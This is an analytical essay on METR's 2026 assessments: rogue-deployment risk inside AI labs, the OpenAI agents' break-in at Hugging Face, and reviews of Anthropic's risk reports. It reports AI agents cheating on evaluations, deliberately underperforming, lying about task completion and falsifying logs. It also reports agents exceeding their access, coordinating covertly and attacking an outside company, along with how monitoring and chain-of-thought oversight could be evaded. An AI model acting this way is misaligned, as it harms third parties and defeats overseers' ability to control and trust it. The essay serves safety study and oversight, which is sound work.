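Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, and the tasks in the trial took two hours on average. METR's formula gives the model about a one-in-three chance of completing a two-hour task alone. This estimate is too high, because the horizon is based on how long tasks take a newcomer, while the trial's times are for maintainers. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At that rate, a task that takes a maintainer two hours would take a newcomer 10 to 36, and the model's predicted chance of success falls to between 3% and 9%.

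Those last figures are probably too low if success only means passing automatic tests. In METR's August 2025 test on real requests, the model's code passed 38% of the time, close to the one-in-three prediction. But none of the submissions that METR's staff read was good enough to add to the project, and the programmers in the trial had to meet that standard before they could stop timing a task.

So the chart implied that the AI would fail at most of the trial's tasks. It didn't imply a slowdown, since a failed attempt can still contain something useful. But a programmer who knows the code well has little to gain from a failed attempt and has to spend time reading it. Barnes is right on this point, and anyone who was shocked by the slowdown because of the chart had probably misread it.

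Her explanation also implies that, if the trend in time horizons reflects real improvement, later tools should do better in the same kind of trial. The 50% horizon on METR's original tasks grew almost fivefold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Over roughly the same period, the measured effect of AI tools on programmers went from 19% more time to 18% less for those who returned and 4% less for newcomers. This change is in the direction her explanation implies, and another clear slowdown would have been a serious problem for her view.

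Going from 119 minutes to 82 on what used to be a 100-minute task is an improvement of only about 1.5 times, though. Withheld tasks may hide some of the gain, but they would have to hide a great deal for the true improvement to be five times. A longer time horizon does seem to go with more help for working programmers, but that help grows much more slowly than the chart might suggest.

The trial now gives less support to Barnes's other claim to TIME, that AI in its current form can be overhyped. Experts who predicted time savings of 38% or more were badly wrong about early 2025. But by August 2026, when TIME published the profile, sceptics who cited the study against current AI were relying on a result about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model more than a year old.

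## The 2026 assessment of rogue deployments at AI companies

Agents now do much of the engineering at the companies that build the most capable models, with far less human checking than in METR's trial, where programmers decided when to use AI and checked what it produced. On 19 May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which studied whether agents inside AI companies could start a rogue deployment and keep it running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they could plausibly start a small one. It did not think they could hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.

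Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment. METR also names Amazon on its home page as a past partner in piloting risk assessments, but Amazon did not take part in the one reported in May. The METR researchers Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra led the work, according to Rob Wiblin's video for 80,000 Hours, *Landmark new METR report* (2026).

TIME dates the work to March, but METR's pilot covered February and March. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) dates the placement of a METR researcher at Anthropic to March, so TIME's date is correct for that part of the work.

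### Why a small breakout would matter

The idea of a rogue deployment comes from Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (June 2024), he defined it as a deployment that runs without the developer's safety measures. His definition includes stolen models and models that employees run in secret. METR's definition is narrower. According to its announcement, quoted in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the study focuses on agents that intentionally cause harm within an AI company.

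Shlegeris argues that an AI that isn't vastly more capable than people would need to take a great many actions to cause a catastrophe, such as gaining power on a global scale, and that each one gives the company a chance to catch it. But starting an unmonitored copy of itself might take very few actions, and nobody would be checking what the copy did after that. Shlegeris thinks that even ten graphics chips for an hour could allow thousands of actions, which the AI could use to look for a more lasting foothold.

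An AI could also copy itself to computers outside the company. Buck Shlegeris suspects this is easier to prevent than a rogue deployment inside the company, because a company can limit how much data leaves its data centre. An internal rogue deployment is easier to stop once somebody finds it, since the company knows where the machines are and can turn them off. In a later comment, Shlegeris still thought the internal kind was probably more important to plan for.

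Even if a company prevented rogue deployments, an agent working with every safeguard in place could still do serious damage, for example by putting subtle errors into safety research. METR's question covers only one route to losing control of AI, though a particularly important one if Shlegeris is right that rogue deployments make the other routes easier.

### What the companies gave METR

The companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. METR also sought nonpublic information about how the companies used and supervised these models. It received:

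- Accounts of how staff used agents. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* quotes Google as reporting AI assistance in "almost all work that involves writing code".
- Enough about the models' design to establish that none of the companies' best models could carry out long step-by-step reasoning without writing it down.
- Statements that the companies had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible. A model trained that way might write tidy reasoning that didn't match what it was doing.
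- Descriptions of the companies' monitoring, along with cases of misbehaviour that they had not made public.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which nonpublic evidence METR could use publicly. The companies had no right to approve METR's conclusions, according to *A CEO Perspective on METR's Frontier AI Risk Findings* (2026) by Scott Meyers, who runs Akerman, a large American law firm. This prevents a company from blocking conclusions it dislikes, but outsiders can't fully check them because some of the evidence may be missing.

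METR assessed separately whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment.

### What the agents could do

METR measured agents' ability with four of its own benchmarks, two from elsewhere, and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It also considered what public information did and didn't show about how AI performs in real work. For instance, if agents could run complicated projects alone, somebody would probably have seen them do it.

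The agents did best on tasks where they could easily check their progress. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR built with Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks.

They were much worse at work that needs strategic judgment. Redwood Research gave Claude Opus 4.7 $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible, and it made nothing in four attempts. Andon Labs put another model, which was not the best available, in charge of a small shop in San Francisco. The model ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom, listed them as merchandise, and made scheduling mistakes that closed the shop for three days.

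These anecdotes are more funny than informative, but they fit METR's explanation. An agent can make a lot of progress on a programming task by trial and error, whereas one failed attempt could expose a covert operation. The agent would also have to guess what the people and programs monitoring it would detect. If the company investigated, the billing records, network logs and the agent's transcripts would all have to be consistent with the same innocent story.

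METR tested part of this directly. The staff member at Anthropic wrote 16 strategies for subverting the company's monitoring that would work and 16 that wouldn't, and 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. With only 32 strategies, a model whose true accuracy was 60% would still get half or fewer right about one time in six. But thinking up a good strategy is probably harder than recognising one, so the result suggests that the models would have been poor at planning a rogue deployment.

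### Whether they would try

METR collected 44 incidents in which an agent went beyond what it was allowed to do, deceived people, or both. They came from the companies' public reports, the companies' private disclosures, and cheating in METR's own tests. METR charted each incident by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and how much it did to avoid detection. More than half involved both.

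In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to use an older model, GPT-3.5, to solve a problem, but its account for this had run out of credit. It noted that the scoring program would check only the answers, then found a free AI model online and used that instead. In another, an agent that had found the answer key deliberately made its own answer worse, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious.

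The number 44 doesn't measure how often agents behave like this, because nobody knows how many runs it came from and a company that looks harder for misbehaviour will have more to report. On the hardest tasks in METR's own tests, the agent had cheated in 16% of the runs that appeared to succeed, according to Secure AI Now. On one programming task, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts once METR made the task hard enough.

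Companies report much lower rates, and Wiblin explains that cheating becomes this common only when a task is very difficult or impossible. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task 29% of the time, compared with 7% for the previous model.

Training can produce this behaviour unintentionally, because reinforcement learning also strengthens cheating that the scoring program missed. METR's case for a motive builds on this. Agents usually have limited computing power, so an agent trying hard to finish a difficult task could gain by taking more, even if it had no goal beyond the task.

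The argument is plausible, but the evidence does not fully support it. An agent using a free model on the internet is very different from one setting up hidden copies of itself on its developer's computers. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

That absence is only partly reassuring. Meyers notes that companies that test for power-seeking and use the results in training may teach the next model to hide it. METR gave little weight to standard tests of what models tend to do, and later evidence supports that decision. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated alignment tests missed severe misalignment in "Hacker-Opus", a reward-seeking model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated cyberattack.

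### What would stop them

Permissions were not much of an obstacle. Agents typically had about the same access as the employee who started them. METR did not see any of the four companies strictly limit all agents or require a person to review their work, although one gave its agents separate logins with tailored access. In a related METR survey of people who work with frontier agents, about 40% said they let agents run any command for low-stakes work.

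The main safeguard was therefore monitoring, in which AI models review what the agents write and do, and flag anything suspicious. One company told METR that its monitors caught more than 80% of the harmful behaviour in a range of scenarios. METR concluded that real monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion comes largely from David Rein, the researcher METR placed at Anthropic. For three weeks he had access to the company's internal systems and red-teamed them by playing the part of a malicious Claude trying to launch a rogue deployment without getting caught. He got past the monitors with modest effort, and found that an agent might be able to obtain enough unmonitored computing power to run roughly one copy of a frontier model. Anthropic fixed one of the flaws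 within a day of his finding it, but Rein suspected that at least 5 to 20 other basic flaws remained.

METR doesn't think a model could have done what Rein did. He could think in private, whereas a model has to work through a hard problem in writing, where a monitor can read it. METR believes monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had been reading his notes.

This is the most important step in the reassuring half of METR's argument, and it has two weak points. It works only if a monitor is reading the agent's plans, and Rein found that some agent activity at Anthropic was not monitored at all. It also assumes that models will continue to need written reasoning. METR tested that assumption by measuring how well models did on four benchmarks without written reasoning, and also relied on what the companies had disclosed about their models' design.

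According to Meyers, METR was careful not to rely on models being honest in their written reasoning. Two companies had publicly reported that they accidentally trained on chains of thought, which could teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. But a model that needs to write out a complicated plan can't easily omit it. In separate work cited by Charnock and colleagues, METR found that giving monitors access to an agent's reasoning raised the average share of misbehaviour they caught from 52% to 80%.

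Rein thought a deeply misaligned Claude might well get away with any single rogue action. It would have to take many to achieve much, though, and he estimated that Anthropic would catch it within days, or weeks at most. By then Claude might have planted weaknesses to exploit later, but he expected Anthropic to find and undo most of them.

### What METR measured and what it judged

METR's conclusion combines evidence of very different quality:

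| | METR's tests and observations | Information from the companies | METR's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Benchmark scores and results on eight open-ended challenges | How staff use agents | Agents could start a small rogue deployment but couldn't hide a large one |
| Motive | Cheating in 16% of apparent successes on the hardest tasks | Some of the 44 incidents | Pressure to finish a task could lead an agent to start one |
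| Opportunity | Rein's red-teaming and models' performance without written reasoning | Model design, training practices and the monitors' catch rates | Monitors would probably catch a model while it was planning |

The entries in the last column are informed opinions. METR didn't calculate a probability that an agent would start a rogue deployment, and "plausibly" could mean anything from a remote chance to a likely one. "Minimal" and "significant scale" are also vague, although Rein's example of a single copy of a frontier model gives some idea of what METR meant by a small deployment.

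Wiblin states that models "have the means, the motive, and the opportunity", whereas METR wrote that they plausibly had them. Booth kept a "might" in his summary for TIME, which is closer to METR's wording.

METR limited its conclusions to the models of early 2026 and expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. Some later evidence supports that expectation. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI's Astra is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without a chain of thought, and better at controlling what appears in one. Both changes weaken the safeguard METR relied on most. They don't show that Astra could hide a rogue deployment, which would also require the strategic judgment that earlier models lacked.

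### Responses and criticism

Anthropic repaired flaws as Rein reported them. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI later committed to giving outside evaluators similar access to their companies. OpenAI had a more pressing reason by then, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

Meyers thinks METR's headline is too comforting. He thinks agents fail to run long covert operations because they lack the skill, not because they are unwilling, and that skill improves fastest. He is right that METR's reassurance depends heavily on the agents' incompetence. But he equates willingness to cheat on a task with willingness to run a secret operation against the company, and METR observed only willingness to cheat.

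His other objections are stronger. METR found that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents, but Meyers points out that the agent didn't attack the monitor in any of them. The finding is therefore weak evidence that monitoring would catch agents that try to defeat it. He also argues that a rogue agent could do harm in minutes by corrupting data or falsifying a result. METR's assurance about large and lasting deployments doesn't rule that out.

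The claim that agents couldn't survive an active investigation has a similar gap, because somebody first has to start one. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's conclusion as evidence that AI companies are handing over too much work to agents they can't fully trust. It calculates from Anthropic's figures that the company's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. AI systems filter and summarise the flags first, so the 50 should be among the most worrying, but whether an investigation begins still depends mostly on AI systems' assessments of other AI systems.

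Pistillo and his colleagues at Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI models, want the government to require companies to report such figures. Wiblin also sees a gap in regulation, and says that transparency laws in California and elsewhere apply only once a company starts selling a model to the public. He is wrong about California, where, as Charnock and colleagues note, SB 53 requires developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Because the companies make these assessments themselves, the law doesn't provide the kind of outside test that METR carried out.

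The test was narrow. Charnock and colleagues, who favour such placements, point out that one person spent three weeks on a subset of Anthropic's monitoring systems. METR's account doesn't mention testing what happens after a monitor raises a flag, such as whether the right person sees it in time to prevent harm. The findings could also go out of date quickly, because companies keep changing their monitoring.

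The pilot also did not show whether Anthropic's monitoring was better or worse than its competitors', since METR had placed nobody inside the other three companies. In October, METR reported the results of a pilot stress test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. The test uncovered several new vulnerabilities there too, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

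## The investigation of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

METR gained access to the inside of OpenAI at the end of July, after AI agents in one of the company's cybersecurity evaluations broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR had placed nobody inside OpenAI for its May assessment. Its investigators found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

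### What happened in July

The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it turned off their usual safeguards against hacking. It relied on a closed environment with no direct internet access to contain the models.

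The agents did share one service, an internal store from which they could install software packages. By May, some had discovered they could leave notes for one another there. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes in the store and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw some of this activity |
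| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | On-call staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI found the takeover and rebuilt the store |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | Nothing |
| 10–13 July | Found exposed Hugging Face credentials and broke in | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July |
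| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's research systems | An alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and then the public |

Hugging Face discovered the break-in and locked the agents out a week before OpenAI worked out that they were its own. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists OpenAI's ignorance of the attack among the main takeaways. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. Three days later, it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation.

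By then the agents had gained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They had gone from running code in one place to controlling machines across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

The decision that looks worst in hindsight came on 27 June, when OpenAI staff advised that there was no need to stop an ExploitGym run even though they already knew that agents in it were using the store as a message board. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

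### What METR could read

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the same day that OpenAI published its findings. Wijk and Cotra had led METR's May assessment, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

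The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, do most of the reading. They described a behaviour, such as trying to alert a human, and the model searched every transcript for it and rated what it found from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then wrote up the results, and the investigators read selected passages themselves.

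GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of analyst because about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. The rest were copies of an unreleased research model. The investigators found that their AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking label, and the analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators caught that mistake, but they expect they missed others, and they can't rule out that the model lied to them.

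The investigators have much better evidence that the records were nearly complete. The first 285 or so transcripts from OpenAI covered only about 30% of the messages about the attack. The investigators noted the gap in their draft, and OpenAI invited them back to read a larger set. They tested this set by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They found a likely author for 99, so OpenAI can't have left out many of the agents that used the board.

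OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the notes from May and the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigators also had no mandate to study how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove nonpublic information from their report.

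A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called the investigation "way too narrowly scoped". The criticism is fair, particularly about 19 July, because a takeover of the developer's own systems bears more directly on loss of control, METR's main concern, than a break-in elsewhere.

### Why they attacked Hugging Face

Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore roughly 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

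On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks posted a request for help. Others soon found it, and one wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting and had worked out how to generate the flag for any task.

The agents could have submitted those flags and passed. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI wasn't running that check. The agents' mistake was reasonable, because the published ExploitGym code does penalise flags obtained in unintended ways, as another commenter on the LessWrong version points out.

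Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Others gave up their own chance of passing so that the group could learn from their failure. When one of them hesitated, another argued that the hesitating agent's run was already spoiled and that the information would "save hundreds", and the first agreed. Some agents learned to falsify the record of their own commands. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, though all were small tests.

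The agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might reveal how the scorer worked. METR examined 533 agents active on the board in this period, and more than 90% quickly joined the attack. Many recognised that it was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents showed some restraint. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher and ask for access to data, because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system). The same agent had found the exposed credentials and the first way into Hugging Face. METR's search found no agent that tried to alert a human, and at most six that considered it.

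### Inferring a motive from written reasoning

To infer a motive, the investigators looked at what agents wrote in their chains of thought around the time they acted. They took the 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when the most agents joined, and had GPT-5.6 Sol label every reason each agent gave. It labelled 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other runs, and 25 as following another agent's assignment or a division of labour.

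Those figures overlap too much to identify a main motive, so the model also assigned one to each agent. It chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. If 15 of the 60 belonged in the other group, the two groups would be about the same size.

A better argument doesn't depend on the labels. The agents could already generate any flag, so they didn't need to steal one, and the task was impossible, so nobody could have published a legitimate solution. But they lacked a way past the check they imagined, and information about the scorer might have given them one.

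A chain of thought can omit or misstate the reasons for an action, but these agents wrote openly about cheating and falsifying records, which makes it less likely that they were tailoring their reasoning for a reader. METR searched for agents that manipulated their chains of thought to fool the scorer and found none. OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought, which reduces the pressure to write what a grader would reward.

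However, many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. Some may have joined because others had, and then written down a reason. METR could have tested this by running the research model again, telling it that nobody would check how it got the flag, and seeing whether it still attacked, but OpenAI had locked the model away. I therefore think the scorer was the most likely motive for most of the agents, but I wouldn't rely much on the 60% figure.

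### Where OpenAI's account differs

METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication. The two accounts agree on the main events but differ on the motive. OpenAI writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", but METR's explanation is more convincing, given what the agents already had. The motive also matters for prevention, because keeping the answers offline would stop an agent that wants to steal them but not one that is trying to find out how it will be marked.

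OpenAI and METR also seem to disagree about tampering. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Yet METR found falsified output in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. In one case, a harmless test command returned a different word from the one it should have. OpenAI may have meant different logs, but it doesn't explain the discrepancy in its report.

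OpenAI's account is the only one that covers training. The company had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for getting around restrictions, for example by copying a hidden program it was supposed to recreate. The model also probed off-limits systems more often as one training run went on. This is a plausible explanation for the behaviour, but METR had no chance to check it.

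OpenAI's own timeline makes it hard to accept the company's description of the incident as an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Agents were leaving one another notes in May and took over the package store in June, and a different model was involved in the takeover of 19 July.

In a July statement quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), OpenAI called the break-in "an unprecedented incident" and an important moment for AI safety. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) called it a "warning shot", a phrase that caught on. OpenAI has also used the phrase, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The description fits in that the agents were only trying to pass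 a test, but the intrusion into Hugging Face was real.

### Consequences up to December 2026

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and running the research model. It has since extended the automated monitoring of chains of thought to training and evaluations, with alerts that reach staff at any hour. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made this claim already knowing what the attack looked like, which makes an attack easier to catch.

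In a 28 July blog post, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR used the incident to argue that AI companies should routinely log such cases and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. OpenAI agreed to METR's investigation the next day. Six of the investigation's seven questions closely resembled ones in the post, so METR could largely ask what it wanted about the events in scope. In November, OpenAI also announced agreements with METR and other outside assessors.

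On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Bonta alleges that the company misled the public and created a public nuisance by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

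The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. OpenAI's own timeline supports that claim, because the company had seen agents use a message board, reach the internet and take over the package store before it restarted the evaluation on 7 July. OpenAI replied that Bonta appears to be singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It has a point about the wider problem, since METR's May report described misbehaviour at several companies, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI took adequate precautions.

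### TIME's sentence and METR's May conclusion

TIME wrote that "an OpenAI model escaped its constraints and hacked another company". The singular is defensible because about 95% of the agents were copies of one model. In early coverage, Fortune (2026) similarly described two models that broke out of a test environment. But TIME's wording omits that hundreds of agents organised themselves, which is the most surprising part.

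"Escaped" is also misleading. The agents got around the limits on their internet access, but METR did not report that the model copied itself out of OpenAI. In the next sentence, TIME wrote that OpenAI was "now working with METR" on an investigation, but METR had published its report the day before, on 26 August.

The attack on Hugging Face differed somewhat from the kind of rogue deployment that METR had considered in May, because OpenAI had started the agents itself, although it had not permitted them to communicate or attack anyone. The takeover of 19 July was closer to what METR had considered. OpenAI describes agents creating administrator accounts and potentially exposing some internal systems to the internet, but does not describe them starting copies of themselves.

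The incident most strongly supports METR's view of motive. In May, METR's evidence for the effect of pressure to finish a task came mostly from cases of cheating on tests. In July, that pressure seems to have led hundreds of agents to attack a real company.

The break-in also fits METR's finding that agents were much better at technical work than at strategy. These agents broke into a well-defended company in a few days, but never discovered that they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. METR had expected poor judgment to make a large operation hard to hide, but this one went unnoticed inside OpenAI for more than a week, even though the agents had made little effort to hide it from people. The attack seems to have surprised even METR's investigators, one of whom titled a personal post on Planned Obsolescence *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

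METR's reassurance depended on monitors reading what agents wrote and on companies investigating what the monitors found. OpenAI had mainly monitored the chains of thought of coding agents used by its staff, not those of agents in evaluations like this one. Once OpenAI investigated properly, it connected its agents to the break-in within about a day, and it had shut down the research model's known runs by 23 July. METR was therefore right that agents couldn't survive a serious effort to stop them.

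Stopping the agents left some of their work in place, however. OpenAI erased their message board when it rebuilt the package store on 6 July, but new agents built another within two days. On 19 July, agents running a different model regained administrator access with keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store. In its May assessment, METR asked whether a group of agents could keep running, but a later group can also use what a stopped group left behind.

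## METR's checks on Anthropic's account of AI-assisted research

The public criticism that Booth linked to in TIME was METR's review of 8 May 2026. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic's evidence didn't show it. In November METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and published a much larger study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. By then the question was whether AI had already doubled Anthropic's pace.

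The concern is that AI could speed up the development of better AI, which would then speed up development further. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's policy, describes the threat as AI that can fully automate, "or otherwise dramatically accelerate", the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons, energy and AI.

### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic reasoned in February that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research because it could not easily do the job of even an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic knows AI research better than other fields and treats it as an early sign of what models could do elsewhere, so it rated the risk "very low" for every kind of research.

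Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show what it could not do. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools.

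The most sceptical answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. So even if every employee had chosen that answer, the result would not have shown that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

The wording may also have pushed people towards the sceptical answer. Employees learned from the survey's title and opening that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a stricter level in the company's safety rules. In the table with the key question, Anthropic asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

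Even so, five of the 16 employees first gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR rated this a minor issue because it had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk, so any corrections were likely to be toward less risk.

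One of the five did not answer the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) objects that Anthropic counted a missing response as a negative one. To be accurate, Anthropic needed to report that 15 employees thought the chance was below 50% and one had not answered.

METR also doubted that employees could answer Anthropic's question accurately. It cited its own trial, in which programmers had misjudged how AI affected their speed. Anthropic's question was harder, because it asked employees to imagine what a fairly new model could do with better tools.

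METR's most important objection was that ruling out the replacement of researchers didn't rule out the danger Anthropic was worried about. METR pointed out that AI could do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of the research. That would fall short of full automation but could speed up progress enormously.

METR also wanted Anthropic to justify its assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research. METR thought the assumption was probably true.

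METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had largely automated a dangerous field. Those months of use are good evidence about Opus 4.6, but a company doesn't have such evidence when it decides whether to release a model. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only had the evidence in the report.

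Anthropic responded by giving METR some further information, including examples of mistakes Opus 4.6 made, which METR found useful but not sufficient. METR also expected Anthropic to correct the survey result, so it published two versions of the review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed the correction. The second version drops the complaint about the missing response and one minor issue, but keeps the criticisms of the survey's design and of Anthropic's reasoning.

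The review is only limited evidence of METR's independence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but had little reason to, because METR rated none of the problems as critical and endorsed the conclusion.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August. Benzinga (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code for the company's products and systems. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not twice as fast, and that it was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests were saturating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the company had a stronger model, called Model 2, that it did not plan to release.

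The factor of two comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR's Ajeya Cotra summarises the July version of the policy. It sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which Anthropic reaches when two conditions hold:

- The company observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
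- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

This is an early-warning threshold, so Anthropic could cross it while the risk of catastrophe was still low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

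METR had read a private version of the August report, in which Anthropic was less definite than in public. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report said the speed-up was real "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

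METR is right about this. No measurement of research speed is accurate enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording gave the false impression that the threshold was safely out of reach. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so "not yet" was an honest best guess, but it should have said how close the estimate was to the threshold.

In the same week as METR's review, Anthropic moved closer to METR's view, saying in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued that Anthropic had already met it.

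But her conclusion depends on the baseline. The policy compares current progress with the *fastest* sustained rate before AI helped much. METR's November study compares it with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, which may have been an unusually slow period for Anthropic. If the company had sustained a faster rate earlier, twice METR's baseline would not be enough.

### How the index measures speed

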